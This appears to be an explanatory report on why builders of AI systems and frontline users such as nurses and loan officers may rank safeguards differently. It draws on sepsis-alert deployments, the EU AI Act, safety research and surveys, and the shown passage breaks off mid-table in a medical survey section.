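# Why builders and frontline users of AI systems disagree about which safeguards matter

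## Who builds, who deploys, who uses, and which safeguards each controls

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide which hospital patients need urgent attention, who gets a loan and what goes into a company's software. Safeguards are measures that prevent such systems from doing harm or limit the harm when they err. Some, such as testing, take effect before anyone uses the system, while others, such as a nurse's power to reject a recommendation, take effect where it is used. People who build AI systems and people who work with them often name different safeguards as important. This matters because an organisation is unlikely to spend money and attention on a protection that its own people think minor. It is unclear whether builders systematically underrate the controls at the place of use, or whether the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

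A *builder* is a person or organisation that designs, trains or sells an AI system. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or software company, that puts the system to use. A *frontline user* works with the system's output, as a nurse, loan officer, fraud analyst or programmer might. One organisation can hold two of these roles. A bank that writes its own credit model both builds and deploys it, and Duke University's health system built the Sepsis Watch alert that its own hospital adopted. Deployers and frontline users are separate categories because the manager who buys an alert and the nurse who answers it do different work and may want different protections.

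*Builder-side safeguards* are protections a builder puts in place before the system reaches its users. These include data checks, testing, model training and built-in refusals. *Deployment-side controls* take effect where people use the system. They include staffing, training, incident reporting, local validation (testing the system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it), override (the user's power to reject or reverse what the system recommends or does) and post-deployment monitoring (checking the system's performance and effects while it is in use). A control belongs to this second group if it takes effect during use, even if the builder designed it. An override button, for example, protects a patient only if the nurse has the time, training and authority to press it.

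### A sepsis alert, before release and on the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that screens for it. The software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's electronic record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

One US company, Bayesian Health, has given a fairly full public account of what a builder can check. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the company's alert for sale. It was the first such clearance for an AI system that monitors patients for sepsis continuously, according to MedCity News (2026). In the summary that the FDA (2026) published with its decision, the company describes these checks:

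- Staff reviewed the code, ran automated tests on the parts and on the whole, and tested the software's security against attack.
- They tested whether the intended users could understand the alert and carry out the critical tasks with it.
- They altered the input data and removed some of it, to see how far measurement error and missing results would change the alert's performance.
- They evaluated the alert on 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals, using physicians' later judgement to settle which of the possible cases had been sepsis.
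- They compared results by race, gender, age and ethnicity and found no statistically significant differences.

The alert missed one of its two preset targets, the share of septic patients it flagged, but the FDA cleared it based on its overall performance. The company has not validated it for children, patients in labour or maternity care, anyone within 90 minutes of surgery, or trauma patients not yet stabilised. Protection then depends on hospital staff knowing about these gaps and acting on them.

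MedCity News reports that many sepsis alerts have run as general decision-support software without FDA review. Their builders may have made every check on the list, but no regulator looked at the results.

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offers a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain that Epic suggested 25 as the threshold for a first evaluation, but each health system chooses its own. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied it at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. To catch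 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A threshold of 25 at both would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and set off more alarms at Emory than were needed to catch 60%.

The right threshold for a sepsis warning depends on the hospital's patients, beds and staff, so nobody can determine it from the builder's own test results. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* points out that beds and staff matter because a warning is of little use if nobody is free to act on it.

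The alert also depends on the hospital's laboratory routines. During a patient's first hour, the Epic model cannot give a reliable score without a complete blood count. Wong and colleagues found that the share of sepsis cases that met the criteria within that hour, before any blood count was available, ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. The alert did not help those patients. A hospital may be able to narrow the gap by drawing and processing blood faster, which Epic cannot do for it.

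Other faults arise from habits that an outsider would be unlikely to think of testing. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of sepsis alerts in the intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Follow-up alerts also kept firing when a nurse had not completed an on-screen form exactly as the software required. Excess alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because there are too many of them.

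The hospital decides, too, how a warning reaches people and who answers it. The options in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* run from pop-up windows and dashboards to ranked worklists, links to ready-made treatment orders, and messages to a response team. WellSpan Health, the subject of AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023), customised its alert settings and had remote nurses assess each alert before recommending a response with the clinical team. (AHRQ is the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality.)

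A hospital can find out much of this before anyone relies on the alert. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, ran the Epic model in silent mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians, and Tuttle and colleagues compared those scores with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without any internal validation, so builders are not the only ones who neglect deployment-side controls.

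Some safeguards need both the builder and the hospital. Tuning a model on local patients is the builder's work because it changes the model itself, but it requires the hospital's records. Bayesian Health has a plan to track its alert's performance after sale, investigate any decline and inform users, but it can hardly do this without data from the hospitals.

### Credit models and coding agents

Finance and software divide the work in the same way. A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software on a programmer's instructions. The safeguards below are typical examples.

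| | Credit model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The bank's own modelling team, or an outside supplier | The AI company that trains the model and sells the agent |
| Deployer | The bank | The software company |
| Frontline user | The loan officer | The programmer |
| Builder-side safeguards | Checks on the data for errors and bias; tests on past loans | Training to refuse harmful requests; tests on coding tasks; cautious default settings |
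| Deployment-side controls | Validation by staff who did not build the model; the loan officer's override; monitoring of refusals and defaults | Limits on the files and systems within the agent's reach; review of its code before release; a way to undo its changes |

Banks have a name, model risk management, for the practice of having people who did not build a model validate and monitor it.

A programmer who uses a coding agent is both a frontline user of the agent and a builder of the program that customers will run. Reviewing the agent's code is therefore both a deployment-side control and a builder-side safeguard. This makes programmers' survey answers hard to sort, because someone who calls code review the most important protection could be speaking in either role.

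### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns a similar division into law. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Providers must make sure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's technical requirements. A deployer that modifies a system can become its provider, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains, so the law allows for double roles like the programmer's.

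Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. They must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it suits the system's purpose. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in the workplace. If the system appears to present a risk, they must suspend its use and report the risk. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial-services law. Much of this depends on the provider's documentation, because deployers monitor the system based on the provider's instructions.

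None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Credit assessment is one of those uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a training duty on providers and deployers, who must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

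### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussion of the gap between builders and frontline users tends to run three claims together:

1. The groups rank safeguards differently.
2. Builders give deployment-side controls less weight than frontline users do.
3. Builders give deployment-side controls too little weight.

Two groups can rank safeguards differently and still give deployment-side controls similar weight overall. Suppose nurses rank staff training first and builders rank post-deployment monitoring first. Both have chosen a deployment-side control. To show that builders give such controls less weight, a researcher needs to measure how much weight each group gives them, for instance by asking both groups to divide 100 points among the same ten safeguards. If builders gave 35 points to the deployment-side controls and nurses gave 60, builders would be giving them less weight,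 but this wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth. *Underrating* a safeguard means giving it less weight than its effect on harm warrants, and the nurses' 60 points don't measure that effect.

A study comparing how builders and frontline users rank or weigh safeguards has to ask both groups the same questions, because answers to different questions can differ even when the groups agree. The questions also have to specify whose job they are about. A builder asked which safeguards matter in their own work will probably name data checks and testing, because builders control those. The same builder may believe that local validation prevents more harm but consider it the hospital's responsibility.

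*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) lists the top priorities of five groups, including clinicians and developers, for trusting medical AI. Accuracy, transparency, privacy and fairness recur on several lists. Clinical workflow sets the clinicians' list apart, while interoperability, the ability to exchange data with other systems, sets the developers' list apart. These differences fit the claim that the groups rank priorities differently, but they don't establish it, because the lists are the paper's own synthesis rather than clinicians' and developers' answers to a common set of questions.

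Judging whether builders give deployment-side controls too little weight requires data on which safeguards prevent deaths, injuries or losses, which opinion surveys cannot provide. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation, silencing repeat alerts and screening by bedside nurses. These are sensible responses to what they found, but they did not measure the effect on deaths. Silencing repeat alerts may even have a drawback. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled an eight-hour mute after each alert, using an untuned version of the Epic model, the model's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell almost to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings that mattered. Frontline staff have good reason to want fewer alarms, but their preference cannot be the standard for judging builders.

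*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, that comes closer to what is needed. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But the quick responses were not assigned at random, and clinicians may have been quicker with patients, or on wards, where the outlook was better anyway. Even a randomised result would not be enough to judge which safeguards matter more, because that also depends on how many deaths builders could have prevented with the same effort, through better data or more testing before release.

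## Theories of why the two groups would see different risks

If builders and frontline users weigh safeguards differently, the remedy depends on the cause. Builders who don't know how a hospital ward works could learn by spending time on one, but that would do little about a disagreement caused by fear of a lawsuit. Research on accidents, automation and the sociology of technology suggests several causes, though most of it predates the AI systems that hospitals and banks now use. Five explanations lead to predictions that researchers can test with surveys, fieldwork and usage records.

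### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, people's assumptions about how a job should go, from *work as done*, how it goes in practice. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, counts design, planning and accident investigation among the activities that depend on imagined work. Someone designing a tool has to picture the conditions in which people will use it, such as how many staff are on shift and what else needs their attention. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation associates designers and managers with work as imagined, and pilots and maintenance technicians with work as done.

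People also imagine how their own work will go, but they can correct themselves quickly. A nurse who starts a shift with a plan may revise it by mid-morning. Hollnagel argues that correction is much harder for people who plan what others will do at another time and place, because their information is late, incomplete and partly out of date. A builder who expects nurses to read every alert may still expect this long after the nurses have stopped.

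Hollnagel warns against concluding that one side is simply right. Frontline users also imagine other people's work, as when a nurse judges how well a company tests its software. Leveson, who has 40 years' experience in safety engineering, objects in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's account of conventional safety practice looks almost nothing like what engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson is defending trained safety engineers, and many people who build AI systems have a different background. Still, the objection is a reason to check how builders picture work, as the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did in fieldwork among builders of medical AI.

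### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge found two ironies in this. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, often with little thought about the support those tasks require.

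The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching a screen takes over clumsily, just when the process is behaving oddly and calls for more skill than usual. Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

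Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to present-day AI. A nurse who uses a sepsis alert still examines patients and so keeps that skill, and the common complaint on wards is that there are too many alarms. A fraud analyst who approves one correct AI decision after another while watching for a rare mistake is closer to Bainbridge's operator.

Together, Hollnagel and Bainbridge suggest that builders will readily endorse human oversight, since their designs rely on it, but will give little weight to the training, staffing and time that make oversight work. Survey researchers would miss this gap if they asked only whether human oversight matters.

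### The failures each group meets

A simpler explanation is that people worry most about failures they have experienced, so the two groups can disagree without either being careless or self-interested. A developer whose model once failed because of mislabelled records will want data checks, while a nurse who has spent a night silencing false alarms will want a say in the alarm settings.

Knowledge of such failures is also hard to pass from one place to another. *Sticky knowledge*, an article on why good practice in healthcare is hard to copy, gives the example of Kate, who explained a new system over relaxed daily lunches at one medical practice. At her next practice, agendas were overbooked and full of conflict, and her new partners had no chance to see how the system might help them. The article calls part of the problem *causal ambiguity*, which means that people don't know exactly why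 something worked or failed in one place, so they can't say what another place must reproduce. A builder who hears that an alert succeeded at one hospital and failed at another may have the same problem.

Frontline users can miss failures too. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how a software error made the machine deliver radiation while indicating that it had not, so the technician gave more. The technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain. A manufacturer that collects reports from many hospitals can spot a pattern that staff at any one clinic would miss.

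If experience explains the gap, people with the same job should disagree when they have seen different failures. For example, builders who have worked on a ward should rank safeguards more like nurses do, and nurses from units with different alarm problems should rank them differently from one another.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

People may also favour safeguards that someone else must carry out. The other party then bears the burden and, if the safeguard fails, much of the blame. Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes one way this can happen. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

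Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room's design had made this mistake easy to make. Plant managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that morning. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

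Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had raised the nose when it should have been lowered. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. French investigators included the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of this focus on the pilots to certification. Under US standards an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when an accident arises from the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

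*Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in British hospitals. National Health Service guidance requires a human to make the final decision, so many software companies add a clinician at the end of the process as a late "bolt-on". That clinician can either check everything, which repeats much of the work the AI was meant to save, or trust the system and risk carrying the moral and legal responsibility for its errors. Overriding the AI may be no safer, because people appear to blame clinicians even for stopping an AI from doing something non-standard.

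Deployers can also shift responsibility. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, found that some entries leave out a system's uncertainty. The people who use the system must then deal with that uncertainty, although the register never explicitly assigns them that responsibility.

If worry about liability explains the disagreement, builders have reason to praise override and human sign-off, because these deployment-side controls cost them little. Clinicians have reason to demand more testing before release. Builders would be less keen on post-deployment monitoring that they would have to pay for or that might expose faults in their product.

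Elish's cases cannot establish that builders choose safeguards for this reason. They concern public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and Elish sets legal liability aside. Blame also does not always fall on the operator. In the Therac-25 case, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus come closer to builders' motives by interviewing AI engineers about where the engineers' responsibility ends.

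### Skill, status and control over one's work

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators probably had motives besides safety. Skill gives workers status inside and outside the workplace, and watching a machine is boring work that carries great responsibility. *Bureaucratic Silences* adds the present-day concern that once automation takes over routine tasks, managers may judge staff by how many cases they process rather than how well they decide them.

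A programmer or radiologist might therefore value the power to override an AI system because it lets them remain a professional, whether or not it prevents errors. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, argues that anyone who calls a technology the best should say for whom. Workers and employers often want different things from the same machine, and people are too quick to dismiss the workers' wishes as irrational resistance. On this view, a preference for override may be reasonable and still be a poor guide to what prevents harm. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by overriding the automatic safety system.

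This explanation is hard to test because professional pride and concern for safety often lead people to want the same thing. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, so that they could still do it in an emergency. One study that Bainbridge cites found that operators with more control over a process had less stress and better health, and stress leads to errors. A nurse who wants to keep making decisions could be motivated by pride, safety or both.

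Cases in which overriding the AI system does not reduce errors could distinguish the motives. If frontline users still want the ability to override in those cases, and want this ability more for skilled work than for drudgery, identity and control are probably part of the reason.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that being closer to a technology does not always mean trusting it more. MacKenzie's diagram plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among the producers, who know the assumptions and awkward judgements behind the results. It falls to a low point, the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but rely on the producers' findings. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology.

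MacKenzie's earlier book, *Inventing Accuracy*, is about nuclear missile guidance. According to the summary in Loukissas's *Reading Response* (2006), people used doubts about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads. Doubt can therefore come from a stake in the outcome as well as from close knowledge.

If the trough applies to AI, builders may be more worried about a model than the hospital managers who bought it. They might press for local validation and post-deployment monitoring that their customers think unnecessary, the reverse of the disagreement people usually suspect. The prediction for nurses is less clear. A nurse who chose the alert might share the managers' confidence, while one who had no say in it might be as doubtful as the builder, for different reasons.

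Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers for a 2005 paper, challenged two parts of this picture. In Lahsen's account, producers and users of climate models were hard to tell apart, and modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. Both objections matter for AI, because a hospital that tunes Epic's sepsis model on its own patients both uses the model and produces knowledge about it, and builders may grow attached to what they have made.

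Confidence in a model is also different from support for a particular safeguard. A builder who doubts a model may run more tests before release without placing any more weight on local validation. A study testing the prediction would have to measure both how much people trust the system and which safeguards they favour.

### Safe software and safe use

While the five explanations concern why people hold their views, Habli and colleagues make a claim about which view is right. They argue that hospitals too often accept a technology-centred account of clinical AI, in which the main question is whether the software performs as well as a person. They would replace "How can we be confident that an AI is safe?" with a question about whether its *use* is safe.

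Their example is a company selling a hospital an AI system that recognises deteriorating patients. The system has impressive accuracy and regulatory approval, and a clinician makes the final decision. But hospitals already have tools that identify many of these patients, and staff do not always step up treatment in response. A more accurate alert will not help much if staff are slow to act on it. Good average performance can also hide failures in groups with little training data, and performance can decline as the patient population changes. Regulatory approval does not determine how a hospital will use the system, so staff may start using a screening tool for diagnosis.

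Habli and colleagues also want builders to start with the difficulties that staff face. Ambulance call handlers miss more than a quarter of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests. Existing AI systems try to do the call handler's job by recognising the arrest. They are highly accurate on past calls but have not been shown to improve results in practice. An AI system could instead clean up poor phone audio or make slurred speech easier to understand. Habli and colleagues also discuss letting the AI decide only the cases in which it can be highly certain, with no human recheck, and leaving the rest to clinicians.

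This argument uses a hypothetical sale as its example, so it cannot show how often each problem occurs. It does establish that accuracy alone is not enough for safety, but not that controls at deployment prevent more harm than safeguards set by builders. The Therac-25's software was dangerous before any clinic made a mistake with it, and only a builder can choose to design for cleaner phone audio.

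Builders can also reply that they can fix a fault once for every user. If the Epic model has an error that affects every hospital using it, one correction does more than hundreds of training programmes that teach nurses to work around it. Some failures also happen too fast for people to handle. Bainbridge held that a failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Elish reports that Uber's software had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

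A fix protects people only once it reaches them, however. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery's radar failed to track it. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* traces the failure to a tiny error in how the software represented time. Corrected software was already on its way and arrived the day after the attack. Similarly, Airbus had recognised the icing problem with its airspeed sensors and begun replacing them before Flight 447 crashed, but the sensors on that plane had not yet been replaced. Until a fix arrives, safety depends on frontline users knowing about the fault and having a way to work around it.

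A central fix also doesn't correct faults that differ from place to place, such as an alert threshold that suits Michigan's patients but not Emory's. If a builder's update introduces an error, that error can reach every hospital at once.

### Predictions and what would count against them

Some of these theories predict the same behaviour. Builders who praise human oversight but neglect training may not understand the ward, or they may be content for the nurse to take the blame. A change in liability law could help distinguish these explanations, since it would change builders' incentives at once without teaching them anything about wards. Evidence of a self-interested motive would not settle whether the favoured safeguard works, since a nurse who wants the power to override the system for the sake of status may still be right that it saves lives.

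| Explanation | Prediction | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work as imagined and the ironies of automation | Builders endorse human oversight but give little weight to the training, staffing and time it needs | Builders weigh training, staffing and time as heavily as frontline users do, and accurately predict how often staff will catch errors |
| Familiar failures | People with the same job weigh safeguards differently if they have met different failures | Builders with long experience on wards answer just like builders with none |
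| Incentives and blame | Each group favours safeguards that the other must carry out, and preferences shift when liability does | Each group gives most weight to safeguards it must carry out itself, or a change in liability has no effect on preferences |
| Professional identity and control | Frontline users want override even where it does not reduce errors, especially in skilled work | Support for override disappears when users learn that it does not reduce errors |
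| The certainty trough | Builders doubt a system more than the managers committed to it, and press harder for local validation and monitoring | Builders are the most confident group, or their doubts lead them to favour only more testing before release |

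## Surveys that put the same questions to builders and to others

Four surveys published since 2022 put the same questions to builders, or to groups close to them, and to other people. Two compare people who work on AI with the US public, one compares staff of leading AI labs with academics and civil society, and one polls people in medicine alongside people in AI and information technology. None asks builders and frontline users to weigh the same list of safeguards.

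A gap between builders and the public is only indirect evidence of a gap between builders and frontline users such as nurses or loan officers, because the public experiences AI systems differently. A loan officer sees many of a credit model's decisions and can notice which refusals look odd, while a loan applicant may never learn that the bank used a model. Patients have little reason to hold a view on how many alarms a nurse can handle in a shift. Comparing builders with the public can still show whether builders' priorities are unusual at all.

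### Values for a clinic and a bank

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people selected to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, such as labelling the data that builders use to train AI. The researchers excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516, 607 and 140 people in the three groups.

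They drew up a list of 12 values, mostly from published AI ethics guidelines, and explained each in plain language. Participants then did three tasks:

- They chose the five values that mattered most for AI systems in general.
- They rated seven of the values on a five-point scale of importance, each in a particular scenario.
- They said which of two conflicting values a product team should put first, such as safety or autonomy.

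In the two high-stakes scenarios, a clinic predicts whether patients have a disease and a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The other two concern targeted advertising and film recommendations.

In the first task, 76% of the public chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

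In the second task, practitioners rated most values lower than the public did, including fairness, which they had chosen more often than the public in the first task. These results are compatible because the first task limited people to five values, while the second let them rate every value as extremely important. Someone who uses the top of the scale sparingly will give lower ratings than someone who doesn't, even if both rank the values in the same order.

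The groups mostly agreed on which value should take priority when two conflict. All three put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. Once the researchers accounted for demographics and scenario, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts.

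### The size of the rating gap

Jakesch and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of being a practitioner from the effects of age, gender, politics and other characteristics. Regression estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others constant, so the practitioner coefficient is the estimated difference between a practitioner and an otherwise similar member of the public. The model's baseline ratings lie between 0.62 and 0.83, which implies a scale from 0 to 1. Each step between neighbouring answers is then worth 0.25, so multiplying a coefficient by four converts it into steps.

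| Value | Practitioner coefficient | Steps on the five-point scale | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10 | −0.40 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Transparency | −0.09 | −0.36 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Privacy | −0.08 | −0.32 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Safety | −0.057 | −0.23 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Fairness | −0.057 | −0.23 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Performance | −0.052 | −0.21 | No |
| Autonomy | +0.005 | +0.02 | No |

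A gap of 0.40 steps is modest. It would result if four in ten practitioners chose an answer one step lower than they would have as members of the public. Individual ratings typically differed from the model's predictions by about a whole step, and the scenario often mattered more than the respondent's job. Ratings of accountability, for example, were 0.72 steps lower for the film service than for the bank. The results for safety and fairness are also fragile. Testing seven values gives seven chances of a false positive, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that.

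The survey found no gap between practitioners and others on autonomy, the value closest to override. If practitioners simply gave lower ratings in general, they should have rated autonomy lower too, so that habit is unlikely to fully explain the gaps on other values. With only 140 practitioners, however, the survey could easily have missed a difference of about a fifth of a step in either direction. People rated autonomy 0.4 steps higher for the clinic than for the bank.

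Autonomy in this survey also differs from a nurse's power to reject an alert. The survey's explanation to participants describes a system that offers people choices and preserves their control over their lives. In the scenarios, the clinic's system automatically adjusts thousands of treatment plans, and the bank's automatically rejects thousands of applications. Neither scenario mentions a clinician or loan officer who could step in, so the autonomy at stake is probably the patient's or the applicant's. The result is weak evidence against the idea that builders care less than others about human control, but it doesn't show how much they value letting staff override the system.

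Accountability, which has the largest gap, is just as hard to interpret. Its explanation covers legal liability, responsibility for developers and operators, and ways for people to appeal. A bank's appeals process is a deployment-side control, but a single rating does not show whether practitioners rated accountability low because they disliked the prospect of liability, as the theory of blame would predict, or because they saw little value in appeals.

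### Who the practitioners were

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. They relied on people's own accounts of their expertise. Volunteers for a survey about AI ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. If so, a random sample of practitioners might have given even lower ratings and shown less enthusiasm for fairness.

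Demographics and politics explain some of the gap, but most of it remains unexplained. Women and Black respondents rated most values higher, and they made up smaller shares of the practitioner sample (40% and 2.2%) than of the public sample (52% and 15%). Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Politics accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness, because 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public.

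Respondents who were familiar with user research, the study of how people use a product, rated privacy, performance, fairness and transparency higher. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to any rating. Studying users may make people care more about these values, which would support the theory that experience shapes which risks people see. But people who already care about these values may instead be drawn to user research.

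### Language models given the same tasks

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave Jakesch's three tasks to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They concentrated on the eight models that gave the most consistent answers and ran each prompt 50 times. In the first task, the models most often chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, which were also the practitioners' top five values. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness, so the public and the practitioners differed on only one of the five.

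The models also ranked all 12 values in an order closer to the practitioners' than to the public's. Correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 with practitioners and from 0.37 to 0.53 with the public. The pattern was weaker in the other tasks. Three of the eight models were closer to the public when rating values in scenarios, and all eight matched both groups about equally well on conflicts.

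Yamani and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up builders' values from training data or from the people whose feedback companies use to train them, but did not test either explanation. The models are from about 2024, so newer ones may answer differently. If the pattern persists, a hospital that asks a chatbot which values its AI policy should stress may get an answer closer to the builders' view than to its patients'.

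A fourth task asked the models to rank concrete software requirements, and their rankings did not always match their stated values. The models generally favoured privacy or fairness when either conflicted with performance in the abstract, but they ranked performance first or second among the requirements in the medical, advertising and entertainment settings. People may be inconsistent in the same way, and Jakesch and colleagues did not ask practitioners to rank requirements. Practitioners' choice of fairness on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that they would protect it when a deadline is close.

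### Optimism about AI and the wish for control

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The survey separates general attitudes to AI from views on control. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults, and between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences were on policy, social science or ethics, so not all of the experts build AI systems.

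The experts were far more optimistic than the public. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24%. Despite this gap in enthusiasm, similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

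The experts' answers also differed by employer. Among those at private companies, the group closest to builders, 39% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public. Company experts were also less likely than university experts to want more control over AI in their own lives (50% versus 61%).

Builders' trust in companies could lead them to underrate outside checks. It could also rest on knowledge of precautions that outsiders never see. Pew did not ask which safeguards people would choose, and it asked about control over AI in people's own lives, which is different from control over an AI system at work. The expert figures describe only those who replied, since nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to correct for those who didn't.

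### Medical respondents who agreed with everything

A poll on medical AI comes closer to frontline users. In *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*, Müller, Patel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 914 people in 143 countries between July 2024 and March 2025, recruiting them through professional networks, conferences and mailing lists. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, each describing a danger. The table gives the percentage who fully agreed.

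| Danger | All respondents | Medical respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI without enough validation | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Regulating so heavily that innovation suffers | 53.6% | 68.6% |
| Losing empathy in care | 58.5% | 73.7% |
| Optimising AI for the wrong targets | 68.6% | 81.3% |
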